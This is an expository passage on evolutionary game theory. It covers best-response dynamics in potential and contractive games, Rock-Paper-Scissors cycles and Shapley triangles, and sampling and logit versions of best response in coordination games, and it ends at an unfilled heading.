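With more strategies, the equation must hold for every set of three. In the game diag(1, 2, 3), both sides are 0, so the equation holds. In the Haruvy and Stahl game, the two sides are 150 and 85, so that game has no potential.

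*On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, by Brian Swenson, Ryan Murray and Soummya Kar, studies potential games between players with separate roles, which also describe separate populations. Its definition of a potential game is slightly wider, allowing each player's gain from switching to be a fixed positive multiple of the change in f. In every such game, almost every starting state has a unique solution, which approaches the set of equilibria exponentially fast. Convergence to a pure equilibrium from almost every starting state also requires the game to be regular. The exponential rate settles a conjecture by Christopher Harris, who had proved the same rate for zero-sum games.

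The result about pure equilibria depends on the populations having separate roles. If players never meet members of their own population, the potential f is linear in each population's shares, and a mixed equilibrium in a regular game is a saddle point of f, as in two-population Hawk-Dove. In a single population, f can be highest at a mixed equilibrium. For example, the game diag(−1, −1, −1) has the potential −½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²), which is highest where all three strategies have equal shares, and every path ends there.

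A potential function also doesn't prevent cycles if everyone revises at once. The anti-coordination game diag(−1, −1) has a potential, yet a population that starts in a pure state and revises simultaneously keeps switching between U and D. When players take turns, the order can matter too. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) cites earlier work on games with randomly drawn payoffs, in which players who revised in random order reached equilibrium but players in a fixed rotation generally did not.

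### Checking whether the game is contractive

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, study games that satisfy

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all population states x and y.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Sandholm (2015) calls these games contractive. The condition requires that when the population moves from x to y, the strategies that gain players lose payoff, on balance, relative to those that players leave.

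For random matching, the condition becomes z·Az ≤ 0 for every z whose entries add up to 0. With two strategies, this means k ≤ 0. With three, we can calculate the slope for each pair while ignoring the remaining strategy:

kᵢⱼ = Aᵢᵢ + Aⱼⱼ − Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼᵢ.

Substituting z₃ = −z₁ − z₂ into z·Az shows that the game is contractive if no slope is positive and the three numbers √(−k₁₂), √(−k₁₃) and √(−k₂₃) could be the side lengths of a triangle, possibly a flat one. If the triangle is not flat, the game is strictly contractive, meaning that z·Az is negative for every nonzero z.

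In the war of attrition, for example, two players wait for a prize, and the one prepared to wait longer gets it. Both pay the cost of waiting until one gives up, and they share the prize if they give up together. For any two waiting times, −k is the difference between their costs. If three waiting times cost 0, 1 and 5, the values of −k are 1, 4 and 5, and their square roots are the sides of a right-angled triangle. Any three increasing costs give a right-angled triangle, however large the prize. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the war of attrition is contractive for any number of waiting times.

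A game with two strict pure equilibria always fails the test, so every coordination game fails it. If i and j are both strict equilibria, Aᵢᵢ exceeds Aⱼᵢ and Aⱼⱼ exceeds Aᵢⱼ, so kᵢⱼ is positive.

### Why play converges in contractive games

The proof uses the gap G. While strategy b is the best reply, ẋ = e_b − x and G = (e_b − x)·Ax. Differentiating this product gives

Ġ = −G + ẋ·Aẋ.

The entries of ẋ add up to 0, so in a contractive game the last term is zero or negative. Therefore Ġ ≤ −G, and

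G(t) ≤ G(0)e^(−t).

When the best reply changes, the old and new best replies earn the same payoff, so G does not jump. The calculation also holds when revising players split over several tied strategies. G therefore goes to zero, and the population approaches the set of equilibria from every starting state.

Hofbauer shows that in a strictly contractive game whose equilibrium uses all strategies, the population reaches equilibrium in finite time. Even near the equilibrium, the population is moving towards a pure state or an edge some distance away, so its speed does not fall to zero. The term z·Az therefore stays below some negative number, which brings G down to zero in finite time. In symmetric zero-sum games, z·Az is always 0, so G = G(0)e^(−t) and the population approaches equilibrium without ever reaching it.

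These games are closely related to evolutionary stability. Suppose that x* is evolutionarily stable and uses every strategy. All strategies earn the same at x*, so (x* − y)·Ax* = 0 for any other state y. Evolutionary stability means that newcomers with the mix x* earn more at y than the existing population does, so (x* − y)·Ay > 0. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

(x* − y)·A(x* − y) < 0.

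Since x* lies in the interior, x* − y can point in any direction, so the game is strictly contractive. An evolutionarily stable state that uses every strategy therefore attracts the population from any starting point. One that leaves some strategies unused may attract only nearby states, as the pure states of a coordination game do.

Mixes that are evolutionarily stable also remain stable under small changes in how players choose. In smoothed best response dynamics, players choose better strategies more often but do not always choose the best. Hofbauer proves that these dynamics converge in every contractive game. As a partial converse, he shows that a game must be contractive if it has an isolated equilibrium that uses all strategies and remains stable under every admissible form of smoothing. For games between separate players, *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*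 (2025) shows that all smooth versions of the dynamic converge locally to an equilibrium if a condition called uniform stability holds around it, while at least some versions do not if the equilibrium is not uniformly stable.

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that when members of a population never meet one another, a contractive game must satisfy the condition with equality everywhere. With two populations, reversing the direction of one population's change reverses the sign of z·Az, so if z·Az is never positive, it must always be zero. This explains why the populations in matching pennies approach their mix but never reach it.

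### Contractive games with limits and disturbances

Chen, Kizilkale and Arcak (2024), in *Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities with Best Response Dynamics*, extend the convergence proof to populations whose possible states are restricted. In one example, drivers choose among three routes with the delays

- 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ on route 1,
- x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ on route 2,
- 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ on route 3.

The game has no potential function. All three slopes are 0, so the game is contractive, and in the simulation the traffic spirals towards an equal split. With 2 minus the delay as the payoff, the game has the same matrix as standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. Chen and colleagues then limit the traffic on one road to 90% of the total and cap the delays on two others. The proof still applies if the revising drivers as a group move towards the best distribution within these limits.

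The analysis also covers disturbances over time to payoffs and to the population's motion. If crowding into a strategy reduces its advantage by at least some minimum amount, the population stays close to equilibrium when the disturbances are small and change slowly, and converges if they fade. The traffic example does not meet this stronger condition.

Exponential convergence also occurs in some games where players choose from a continuous range of strategies. In a Tullock contest, each player's chance of winning a prize is typically their share of the total effort. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) proves that continuous-time best-response dynamics come within ε of equilibrium in a time of order ln(1/ε).

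### Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal wins and losses

Suppose that a win earns w, a loss costs l and a tie is worth 0. The payoffs are

- F_R = wx_S − lx_P,
- F_P = wx_R − lx_S,
- F_S = wx_P − lx_R.

The slope for each pair of strategies is l − w, so the game is contractive if and only if w ≥ l. It never has a potential function, because the two sums in the potential test, −3l and 3w, are different.

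We can tell what happens in each case by following the best available payoff, M. While Rock is best, everyone who revises chooses Rock, and Rock's payoff moves towards 0, which is what Rock earns against itself. The same is true of Paper and Scissors, so M(t) = M(0)e^(−t) as long as the population keeps switching from one strategy to the next.

Paper replaces Rock as the best reply, Scissors replaces Paper, and Rock replaces Scissors. Viossat derives this order from the improvement principle: while everyone switches to strategy i, another strategy can match i's payoff only if it does better against i than i does against itself.

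Now suppose Scissors have just caught up with Paper. Both earn M. The three payoffs always add up to w − l, so Rock earns w − l − 2M. As players switch to Scissors, let s be the share who have not revised since the turn. Rock then earns s(w − l − 2M) + (1 − s)w, and Scissors earn sM. These are equal when

s = w/(3M + l).

At the next turn, the best payoff is therefore

M′ = wM/(3M + l), or equivalently 1/M′ = (l/w)(1/M) + 3/w.

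The table applies this formula to a population that starts with everyone playing Rock.

| Win w | Loss l | Payoff at the mixed equilibrium | Times of the first four turns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.10, 1.79, 2.20, 2.48 | Approaches the equilibrium but never arrives |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.92, 1.45, 1.63, 1.72 | Arrives at time 1.79 |
| 1 | 2 | −1/3 | 1.39, 2.40, 3.22, 3.97 | Approaches a triangular cycle |

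**Wins equal losses.** With w = l = 1, 1/M rises by 3 from one turn to the next, so turn n comes at time ln(3n). The best payoff M falls toward 0, and it is 0 only at the equilibrium, so the population approaches the equilibrium. It turns 49 times in the first five units of time and keeps turning forever.

**Wins exceed losses.** The payoffs add up to w − l, so the best of them is at least (w − l)/3 and equals this value only at the equilibrium. M falls to it at time

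t = ln(3M(0)/(w − l)).

With w = 2 and l = 1, a population that starts with everyone playing Rock has M(0) = 2 and reaches the equilibrium at time ln 6 ≈ 1.79. Before it arrives, it makes infinitely many turns, at shorter and shorter intervals. *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Bednarik and Hofbauer, 2017) shows that a simulation in discrete steps can behave differently, even if the steps are small.

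**Losses exceed wins.** The equilibrium payoff (w − l)/3 is now negative, but M still moves towards 0, so the population cannot approach the equilibrium unless it starts there. The states with M = 0 form a triangle around the equilibrium, and paths approach this triangle from both inside and outside. It is called the Shapley triangle after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 published the first example of fictitious play that cycles instead of converging. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) studied the triangle in detail in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*.

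With w = 1 and l = 2, one corner has Rock, Paper and Scissors at shares 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the other two corners rotate these shares. From this first corner, players switch to Rock. After ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time, the shares of Paper and Scissors have halved, and the population is at the next corner, (4/7, 1/7, 2/7). A full lap takes ln 8 ≈ 2.08. In general, each side takes ln(l/w), so the cycle is slow when losses are much larger than wins.

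Players earn more on average along this cycle than at the equilibrium. In every match with a winner and a loser, the loser loses l − w more than the winner gains, and such matches are most common at the equilibrium, where the three strategies are equally common.

A population that starts exactly at the equilibrium can stay there or leave. Traced backwards, a path inside the triangle makes turns that come closer together and reaches the equilibrium in finite time, like a forward path of the game with w > l. Paths that spiral out of the equilibrium therefore have no initial direction. Any state inside the triangle can lie on such a spiral. But from every starting point other than the equilibrium, there is only one solution.

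### Unequal strategies

The three wins and the three losses need not be the same size. If ties are worth 0, the population spirals outward when the product of the losses exceeds the product of the wins, and inward when it is smaller. On the Shapley triangle, a lap takes

ln(product of losses ÷ product of wins).

This is because the shares of strategies that nobody switches to shrink by the inverse of that ratio over a full lap.

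Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, compare two games that look almost the same:

- Game A has the rows (0, −1, 3), (2, 0, −1) and (−1, 3, 0), with an equilibrium at (0.41, 0.31, 0.28).
- Game B has the rows (0, −3, 1), (1, 0, −2) and (−3, 1, 0), with an equilibrium at (0.28, 0.31, 0.41).

In game A, the product of the wins is 18 and the product of the losses is 1, so the population reaches the mixed equilibrium. In game B, the wins multiply to 1 and the losses to 18, so the population approaches a triangular cycle, and each lap takes ln 18 ≈ 2.89 units of time.

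The product rule covers more games than the contractive test. Suppose that when strategies 1 and 2 meet, strategy 1 loses 2 and strategy 2 wins 1. The slope for this pair is 2 − 1 = 1, so the game is not contractive. But if the other two wins are 10 each and the other two losses are 1 each, the product of the wins is 100 and the product of the losses is 2, so every path still spirals in to the equilibrium, even though the equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable.

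### Gilboa and Matsui's cycle without an equilibrium

In *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, Gilboa and Matsui use a game of this kind to show that the cyclically stable sets of a game may contain no Nash equilibrium at all. The strategies are L, C and R, and the only equilibrium is a mix of all three. Every path that starts elsewhere approaches a triangle whose corners have the following shares:

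| Corner | L | C | R | Players now switch to | Other shares shrink by the factor | Time to the next corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | R | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Q | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 | C | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| R′ | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 | L | 0.625 | 0.47 |

We can check that the path through these corners returns to its starting point. From P, the shares of L and C are multiplied by 0.4, falling to 0.16 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.64 plays R, which gives Q. From Q, the shares of L and R are multiplied by 0.25, falling to 0.04 and 0.16, which gives R′. From R′, the shares of C and R are multiplied by 0.625, falling to 0.50 and 0.10, which returns the population to P. The product of the three factors is 1/16, so a lap takes ln 16 ≈ 2.8 units of time.

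Small errors in what players see move the corners slightly. The population then stays in a band around the triangle, which narrows to the triangle as the errors shrink. The triangle is accessible from every state, including the equilibrium, but no state outside the triangle is accessible from it. The triangle is therefore the only cyclically stable set.

Gilboa and Matsui do not consider this a flaw in their concept. They argue that if their account of how people adjust is reasonable, Nash equilibrium may be the wrong tool for studying how behaviour evolves in large populations. Their conclusion depends on the revision rule, but the cycle does not require precise payoff values. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, it persists under any small change in payoffs that leaves the losses larger than the wins.

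### Averages over the cycle

The population returns to its starting point after each lap, so the average of ẋ over a lap is zero and the average state equals the average choice of the revising players. A strategy's average share is therefore the fraction of the lap during which players switch to it. In Gilboa and Matsui's game, the average shares are 17% for L, 50% for C and 33% for R.

Benaïm and colleagues call this average the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon". They use "polygon" because cycles with more strategies can have more sides. In game B the TASP is (0.29, 0.34, 0.37), close to the equilibrium of (0.28, 0.31, 0.41). In Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal wins and equal losses, the TASP and the equilibrium are identical. Someone who looked only at average behaviour could easily mistake a cycling population for one at equilibrium.

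These averages never converge under fictitious play. It runs on a logarithmic clock, so each lap in Gilboa and Matsui's game takes 16 times as many rounds as the one before. Benaïm and colleagues show that if players give more weight to recent rounds, play cycles at a steady pace and its average converges. If they discount old rounds slowly, the limit is close to the TASP.

Unlike best response paths, replicator paths move outward to the edges of the triangle of population states when losses exceed wins, and the population spends longer and longer near each pure state in turn. But the time average of such a path approaches the same Shapley triangle as the best response dynamic. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved this for Rock-Paper-Scissors, Shapley's game and a three-player version of matching pennies by James Jordan. The later theorem by Hofbauer and colleagues, described in the section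 on the revision rule, explains why the two dynamics agree in this way.

### Larger games

With more strategies, a cycle can even eliminate all the equilibrium strategies. Viossat constructs a game with six strategies in which strategies 1, 2 and 3 form one version of Rock-Paper-Scissors and strategies 4, 5 and 6 another, both with losses larger than wins. The only Nash equilibrium is an equal mix of the first three. If the population starts with only these three and away from the equilibrium, it spirals outward towards a corner with the shares 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. Strategy 4 earns 3 against strategy 3 but −4 against strategies 1 and 2, so at that corner it earns

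(−4 − 12 + 27)/13 = 11/13.

The best of the first three strategies earns 0 there, so players switch to strategy 4 before the population reaches the corner, then to 5, to 6 and back to 4. The first three strategies never become best replies again, and their shares shrink as e^(−t). This happens from almost every starting state, and small changes in the payoffs do not prevent it.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a general test for whether a cycle is stable in games between separate players. The test takes a repeating sequence of pure strategy combinations and calculates how small differences in the starting point grow or shrink over one lap. The eigenvalues of a matrix determine whether the cycle is stable, and a computer can find the answer in polynomial time. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle is stable under the best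 response dynamic if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamic.

We can show that some cycles are stable without knowing the size of the payoffs. We draw an arrow from one combination of pure strategies to another whenever a single player would gain by making that change. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable if no arrows lead out of it. This covers Shapley's and Jordan's games, which both have cycles of six combinations. Cycles of four, as in matching pennies, are a special case in which the best response dynamic converges to the mixed equilibrium.

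Lasting cycles cannot occur if one of two players has only two strategies. Berger proved that fictitious play always converges in these games, however many strategies the other player has. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026) extends the result, under some further assumptions, to players who do not rank risky options by their average payoff.

### Games where best replies and imitation lead to different equilibria

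If a game has several stable equilibria, we also need to know which of them a given population reaches. In the Haruvy and Stahl game, the best response and replicator dynamics lead to the same equilibrium from all but a thin sliver of starting states. Golman and Page construct games with three strategies in which they almost never do. For a number N greater than 1, the rows of the payoff matrix are

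(1, −N, −1/N), (2 − N³, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0).

The pure states of strategies 1 and 2 are both strict equilibria. When N = 10 and the population is divided equally among the three strategies, strategy 1 earns about −3, strategy 2 earns about −331 and strategy 3 earns 0.

Under the best response dynamic, everyone who revises at first chooses strategy 3. The shares of strategies 1 and 2 shrink at the same rate, even though strategy 2 earns far less. Strategy 2 does badly only because of its enormous losses against strategy 1, so its payoff rises as strategy 1 disappears. After 5.1 units of time, the share of strategy 1 has fallen to 0.2% and strategy 2 has become the best reply. The whole population then moves to strategy 2.

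Under the replicator dynamic, strategy 2 dies out almost immediately because its payoff is very low. Strategy 1 does badly only against strategy 2. Once strategy 2 is gone, strategy 1 earns about 0.45 and strategy 3 still earns 0, so the population moves to strategy 1. As N grows, the share of starting states from which the two dynamics agree shrinks to zero.

Golman and Page also find a condition that is necessary, but not sufficient, for the two dynamics to disagree almost everywhere in such a family of games. If a pure equilibrium remains evolutionarily stable within a fixed neighbourhood however extreme the payoffs become, its best response region must shrink to nothing. Otherwise, part of that region would lie close to the equilibrium, and both dynamics would lead to the equilibrium from there. In the example, strategy 3 is the initial best reply almost everywhere when N is large, although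 it is not an equilibrium.

They concede that their three-strategy games are unlikely to arise in the real world, and offer a more natural example with four strategies. People can hunt hare alone for a safe payoff of 2, or hunt stag, which pays N + 1 with another stag hunter and 1 otherwise. They can also try to cooperate without protecting themselves, or prey on people who do. When N is large and people choose best replies, nearly all of them first become predators. By the time their victims are rare, stag hunters are rare too, so the population settles on hare. Imitation leads to stag hunting instead, because stag hunters earn more than average once they make up more than a small share of the population. This reverses the result in the three-strategy games, where the best response dynamic reaches the better equilibrium.

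## How much players know about the population state

Under the best response dynamic, every revising player knows either the exact population state or the exact current payoff of every strategy, including strategies nobody uses. Players who revise at the same moment have the same information, so they choose the same strategy unless there is a tie. Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, consider such precise information exceptional in many settings where evolutionary models are appropriate.

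The coordination game diag(1, 2) shows how precise the information has to be. D is the best reply when more than 1/3 of the population plays it. If 33.34% play D, then D earns 0.6668 and U earns 0.6666, and every revising player has to notice the difference of 0.0002. Someone who estimated the state by polling would need about 20,000 answers for a true share of 34% to be two standard errors above the threshold.

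Gilboa and Matsui's original model in *Social Stability and Equilibrium* allows players to misjudge the state, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero, so the errors affect their choices only when the best strategies have nearly equal payoffs. A person who judges the population from two acquaintances makes much larger errors.

Sandholm objects that the best response rule is discontinuous and so requires more precise information than simple players are likely to have. In the same chapter, Sandholm also replies that discontinuous rules define important ideal cases. An ideal case is most useful if its predictions still hold when players know a little less, but in coordination games they do not always hold.

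### Replying to a sample of two

Suppose that a revising player observes two randomly chosen people and chooses the best reply to that sample, as if the whole population were divided in the same way. This is the sampling best response dynamic with samples of two. In diag(1, 2) there are three possible samples:

- Both people play U, with probability (1 − d)². The player chooses U.
- One plays U and the other D, with probability 2d(1 − d). Against this sample U earns 1/2 and D earns 1, so the player chooses D.
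- Both play D, with probability d². The player chooses D.

The player therefore chooses D with probability 1 − (1 − d)², and

ḋ = 1 − (1 − d)² − d = d(1 − d).

This is positive whenever both strategies are in use, so D's share grows to 1 from any positive starting share. The mixed equilibrium d = 1/3 is no longer a rest point, because 5/9 of the revising players choose D there.

Starting from d = 0.1, the population converges to U if players know the state exactly, but to D if they rely on samples of two. With exact information, all revising players choose U, and the share playing D falls to 1% after 2.3 units of time. With samples of two, 19% of revising players see at least one D player and choose D, almost twice the share currently playing it. The ratio d/(1 − d) then grows in proportion to e^t, so D's share passes 1/3 after 1.5 units of time, 1/2 after 2.2 and 99% after 6.8.

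Sampling errors do not cancel out here. A player who samples no D players underestimates D's share but would have chosen U anyway, whereas a player who samples one D player overestimates that share and chooses differently as a result.

The path is also S-shaped, since d(1 − d) is largest at d = 1/2. With exact information and identical payoffs, the best response path in this game is always steepest at the start. People who see very little can therefore produce an S-shaped adoption curve, even if they all have the same payoffs and reply to what they see.

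Larger samples bring the threshold back, but not in a regular way:

| Sample size | The player chooses D after seeing | Share of D above which D takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One D player | None: the state never moves |
| 2 | At least 1 D player | 0 |
| 4 | At least 2 | 0.232 |
| 5 | At least 2 | 0.131 |
| 100 | At least 34 | About 0.313 |
| Exact knowledge | – | 0.333 |

The threshold is lower with samples of five than with samples of four because two D players are easier to find among five people than among four. In a large population at d = 1/3, close to half of all large samples favour D. That is more than a third, so D spreads from there. The unstable mix is at a lower d, where only about a third of samples favour D. It is about 0.20/√k below 1/3 for large samples of size k, according to a formula in Minoru Osawa's *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion*.

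The table omits samples of three because one D player among three leaves U and D exactly tied. If players break ties by tossing a coin, D takes over from any positive initial share, but if they always choose U, D takes over only if its initial share is above 1/2. Tie-breaking matters because tied samples occur at every state where both strategies are in use, not only at d = 1/3.

Sampling reduces what players must know about each other, but they still have to know the game. Sandholm calls such rules prospective, because players work out what would do well if their sample were representative, rather than react to payoffs they can see. Rajiv Sethi proposed a less demanding rule in 2000, in which a revising player tries each strategy once against a random opponent and keeps whichever did best. Oyama and colleagues point out that the two kinds of rule can lead to very different behaviour. In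 one of Sethi's examples, a large part of the population uses strictly dominated strategies at the only stable rest point. Players who reply to samples never choose such strategies, since no sample makes them best.

### How many poorly informed players it takes

A strategy is p-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever at least a share p of the population plays it. In diag(1, 2), D is p-dominant for every p above 1/3, and U is p-dominant for every p above 2/3. Every strict equilibrium is 1-dominant, and the property becomes stronger as p falls, until at p = 0 only a strictly dominant strategy satisfies it.

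Suppose that D is 1/k-dominant in a two-strategy game and that players use samples of size k, with k at least 2. A single D player in the sample is then enough to make D the best reply. The probability of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − d)^k, so

ḋ = (1 − d) − (1 − d)^k,

which is positive whenever 0 < d < 1. Sandholm proved a version of this result for finite populations in 2001.

Oyama and colleagues let the sample size vary from one revision to the next. Let λⱼ be the probability of a sample of size j, and let c = (k − 1)/k. They prove that a 1/k-dominant strategy takes over from any positive share if

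λ₁(1 − c) + λ₂(1 − c²) + … + λₖ(1 − cᵏ) > 1/k.

This condition concerns only players with samples of size k or smaller. The other players may have samples of any larger size, or even know the exact state.

The proof considers the population on either side of d = 1/k. Above this point, players with large samples help D to spread. To show this, Oyama and colleagues consider a fair die with k faces. However many times we roll it, at least one face comes up in at least 1/k of the rolls. All faces are equally likely to do so, so any particular face does so with probability at least 1/k. A player with a large sample therefore chooses D with probability at least 1/k when d = 1/k, and with probability greater than d when d is above 1/k.

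When d is below 1/k, players with large samples may rarely choose D, and the proof allows for the worst case, in which they never do. Players with small samples then have to replace all the D players who revise. The condition above holds exactly when their probability of choosing D exceeds d at d = 1/k. This probability is a concave function of d that starts at zero, so it then also exceeds d at every smaller positive d.

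The required share of small samples is modest. In one of their examples, the payoff rows are (4, 0) and (3, 3 + ε), with a small positive ε. Both pure states are strict equilibria, but strategy 2 is 1/4-dominant. A player with a sample of four chooses strategy 1 only if all four people play it. Strategy 2 takes over if at least 37% of revising players have samples of four, whatever the sample sizes of the others. It also takes over if sample sizes follow a Poisson distribution with a parameter below 4.97 and players who see nobody do not revise.

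The corresponding conditions for k = 2, which apply to diag(1, 2), are stricter. They require either that about 67% of revising players have samples of two or that the Poisson parameter is below 1.109, which means an average sample of fewer than 1.7 people. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since 60% with samples of two is enough in diag(1, 2) if everyone else knows the exact state.

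Small samples can also select an equilibrium when no strategy is 1/2-dominant. Oyama and colleagues show this in a three-strategy game due to Peyton Young, with the payoff rows (6, 0, 0), (5, 7, 5) and (0, 5, 8). All three pure states are strict equilibria. With samples of two, players choose strategy 1 only if both people they see play it, so

ẋ₁ = −x₁(1 − x₁),

and strategy 1 dies out. They choose strategy 3 if they see it twice or see it together with strategy 2, which gives

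ẋ₃ = x₃(x₂ − x₁).

Strategy 3 therefore grows as soon as strategy 2 is more common than strategy 1. If all three start with equal shares, everyone ends up playing strategy 3. With exact information, strategy 2 is the best reply at the equal split and takes over instead. Models with rare mistakes also select strategy 2 in this game.

### When some players know more than others

Poorly informed players may also be too few to carry the population all the way to D. Suppose that a share α of revising players in diag(1, 2) have samples of two, while the others know the exact state. Below d = 1/3, the informed players choose U, so

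ḋ = α(2d − d²) − d = d[α(2 − d) − 1].

The outcome depends on α:

- If α is at most 1/2, ḋ is negative at every positive share below 1/3. The population goes to U from below 1/3 and to D from above, as with exact information.
- If α is between 1/2 and 3/5, ḋ is positive at small shares of D and negative at shares just below 1/3. In between, at d = 2 − 1/α, there is a stable mix.
- If α exceeds 3/5, ḋ is positive up to 1/3 and beyond, so D takes over from any positive share.

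With α = 0.55, the stable mix is d = 2/11 ≈ 0.18. At this mix, 33% of the players with samples of two choose D, and all the informed players choose U. If D's share rises slightly, fewer players switch to D than leave it, so the share falls back. The population approaches this mix from every starting point where D's share is positive and below 1/3, though slowly. Near the mix, the remaining distance halves about every seven units of time.

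In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, Srinivas Arigapudi, Yuval Heller and Amnon Schreiber prove that if all players have the same sample size, and that size is larger than one, a two-strategy coordination game has at most one mixed rest point, and any such point is unstable. Stable miscoordination therefore requires players whose information differs.

Their explanation uses the probability that a revising player chooses D, as a function of d. This function rises from 0 to 1 as d does, so its average slope is 1. With one sample size, the slope has a single peak, and the mixed rest point lies near it, where the slope is greater than 1. A small increase in D's share therefore raises the probability of choosing D by more than that increase. When some samples are small and others large, the slope can have two peaks with a flatter stretch between them. A rest point on the flatter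 stretch is stable. In the example with α = 0.55, the slope at the mixed rest point is 0.9.

Arigapudi and colleagues show that such cases are common. They consider games in which matching on one strategy pays u and matching on the other pays 1. If all samples in a population are smaller than u + 1 and some are larger than 1, there is always some fraction of players for whom a large increase in sample size creates a stable mix of the two strategies. Better information for some players can therefore keep the whole population from coordinating on one strategy.

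Miscoordination can be more frequent when two populations prefer different outcomes. In one of their examples, each population values matching on its preferred strategy 20 times as much as matching on the other. Half the players in each population have samples of three, and the other half have samples of 1,000. At the stable mix, 65% of matched pairs fail to coordinate. In another example, the ratio is 5, and half the players have samples of one while the other half have samples of five. The populations then converge to a mix from almost every starting state, because neither pure equilibrium is stable.

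These mixes are usually not Nash equilibria. At d = 2/11 in diag(1, 2), U earns 0.82 and D earns 0.36, so anyone who chooses D gives up more than half of the available payoff. Arigapudi and colleagues offer two reasons why players might not gather more information despite this loss. In markets such as housing, first-time buyers keep arriving and deal with experienced investors, so there are always some people with little information. People also tend to overestimate how accurately small samples represent a population, a bias psychologists call the "law of small numbers".

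### Noise in payoffs

Players may instead know the state but assess payoffs with random error, or have temporary personal reasons to prefer one strategy. The most common version is the logit rule, in which the probability of choosing a strategy is proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η is the noise level. With two strategies and η = 0.1, players choose the better one 73% of the time if it earns 0.1 more, and 99.3% if it earns 0.5 more. As η shrinks to zero, the rule approaches an exact best reply.

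In diag(1, 2), D earns 3d − 1 more than U, so the logit dynamic is

ḋ = 1/(1 + e^(−(3d − 1)/η)) − d.

The velocity no longer jumps at d = 1/3. With η = 0.1, it changes by at most 6.5 per unit change in d, so by the standard uniqueness theorem exactly one solution starts from each state. At d = 1/3, half the revising players choose D, so ḋ = 1/6 and the population moves towards D. A coin toss would affect choices only at the tie, but noise also affects them when d is just below 1/3, where almost half the revising players choose D.

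The unstable mix must therefore lie below 1/3. At a rest point ḋ = 0, which we can rewrite as

ln(d/(1 − d)) = (3d − 1)/η.

For η = 0.1, both sides are about −0.82 at d = 0.306. A population that starts at d = 0.32 goes to U with exact payoffs and to D with this amount of noise. More noise moves the unstable mix further down:

| Noise level η | Stable share of D close to U | Unstable mix |
|---|---|---|
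| 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.306 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.266 |
| 0.3 | 0.062 | 0.185 |

At a noise level of about 0.321, the two states in each row merge and disappear. Just above that level, the only rest point has about 99.8% of the population playing D. Osawa describes a use for this effect that Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proposed in 2023. A planner can move a population off an inferior technology by raising the noise above the critical level for a while and then lowering it. The population switches to the better technology while the noise is high and stays there afterward.

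Noise also brings back some of the delay near the threshold that the exact rule removes. With η = 0.1, starting ten times closer to the unstable mix delays departure by about 0.43 units of time, compared with 3.45 under the replicator dynamic. In the anti-coordination game diag(−1, −1), the mix stays at 1/2, but the population no longer reaches it in finite time. This makes little practical difference, because the distance shrinks roughly as e^(−6t) near the mix.

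The logit equation has the form ḋ = G(d) − d, which also describes people who know the state exactly but have different thresholds. Sandholm notes that noisy-choice dynamics of this kind can describe populations whose members optimise exactly but differ in their payoffs. Data on the shares alone would therefore not be enough to distinguish people who make mistakes from people with different tastes.

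Arigapudi and colleagues find that stable miscoordination requires implausibly high noise if all players have the same noise level, but moderate noise can be enough if the levels differ between players.

### Small samples and noisy choices together

Osawa's 2026 paper combines the two kinds of error. A revising player samples k people, calculates what each strategy would earn against that sample, and chooses by the logit rule. A sampling logit equilibrium is a rest point of the resulting dynamic.

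Noise combined with sampling can have very different effects from noise alone. Suppose that everyone in diag(1, 2) starts by playing U and that η = 0.1. If players know the state, D's share rises only to about 0.005% and stays there. If they use samples of two, occasional mistaken choices of D are enough to make it spread, because anyone who sees a D player in their sample almost always chooses D. Half the population plays D after about 10 units of time.

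Osawa determines when this happens in two-strategy coordination games with different payoffs for matching on the two strategies. For samples of size k, the equilibrium is unique at every noise level, and the population approaches it from every starting state, exactly when the mixed equilibrium is at most 1/k. In diag(1, 2) the mixed equilibrium is 1/3, so this covers samples of one, two and three. It includes samples of three because the logit rule treats tied strategies equally. As the noise shrinks, the unique equilibrium approaches the pure state in which everyone plays D. With samples of four or more, there are three equilibria when noise is low, and the middle one is unstable.

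A population can take a long time to reach an equilibrium, even when it is unique. When each player samples one other person, players mostly copy the person they see, so only mistakes move the population towards D. At η = 0.1, a player who sees someone playing U chooses D about once in 22,000 revisions, so most players still choose U after thousands of units of time.

Osawa shows that, for large samples, sampling error makes the worse strategy more popular than noise alone would. At d = 0.25, D earns 0.25 less than U. With η = 0.2, players choose D 22% of the time if they know the state exactly, and about 24% of the time if they rely on samples of 100. The share rises because a sample that overstates D's relative payoff raises the probability of choosing D by more than an equal understatement lowers it. Osawa calls this effect a variance premium. When d is above 1/3, U is the worse strategy,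 so the premium favours U.

If payoffs are not linear in the population shares, sampling errors also bias the average estimate of a payoff, upwards if the payoff curve is convex and downwards if it is concave. This assumes that players calculate payoffs as if the sample were the population, and another estimation method could remove the bias.

### Anticipating the path

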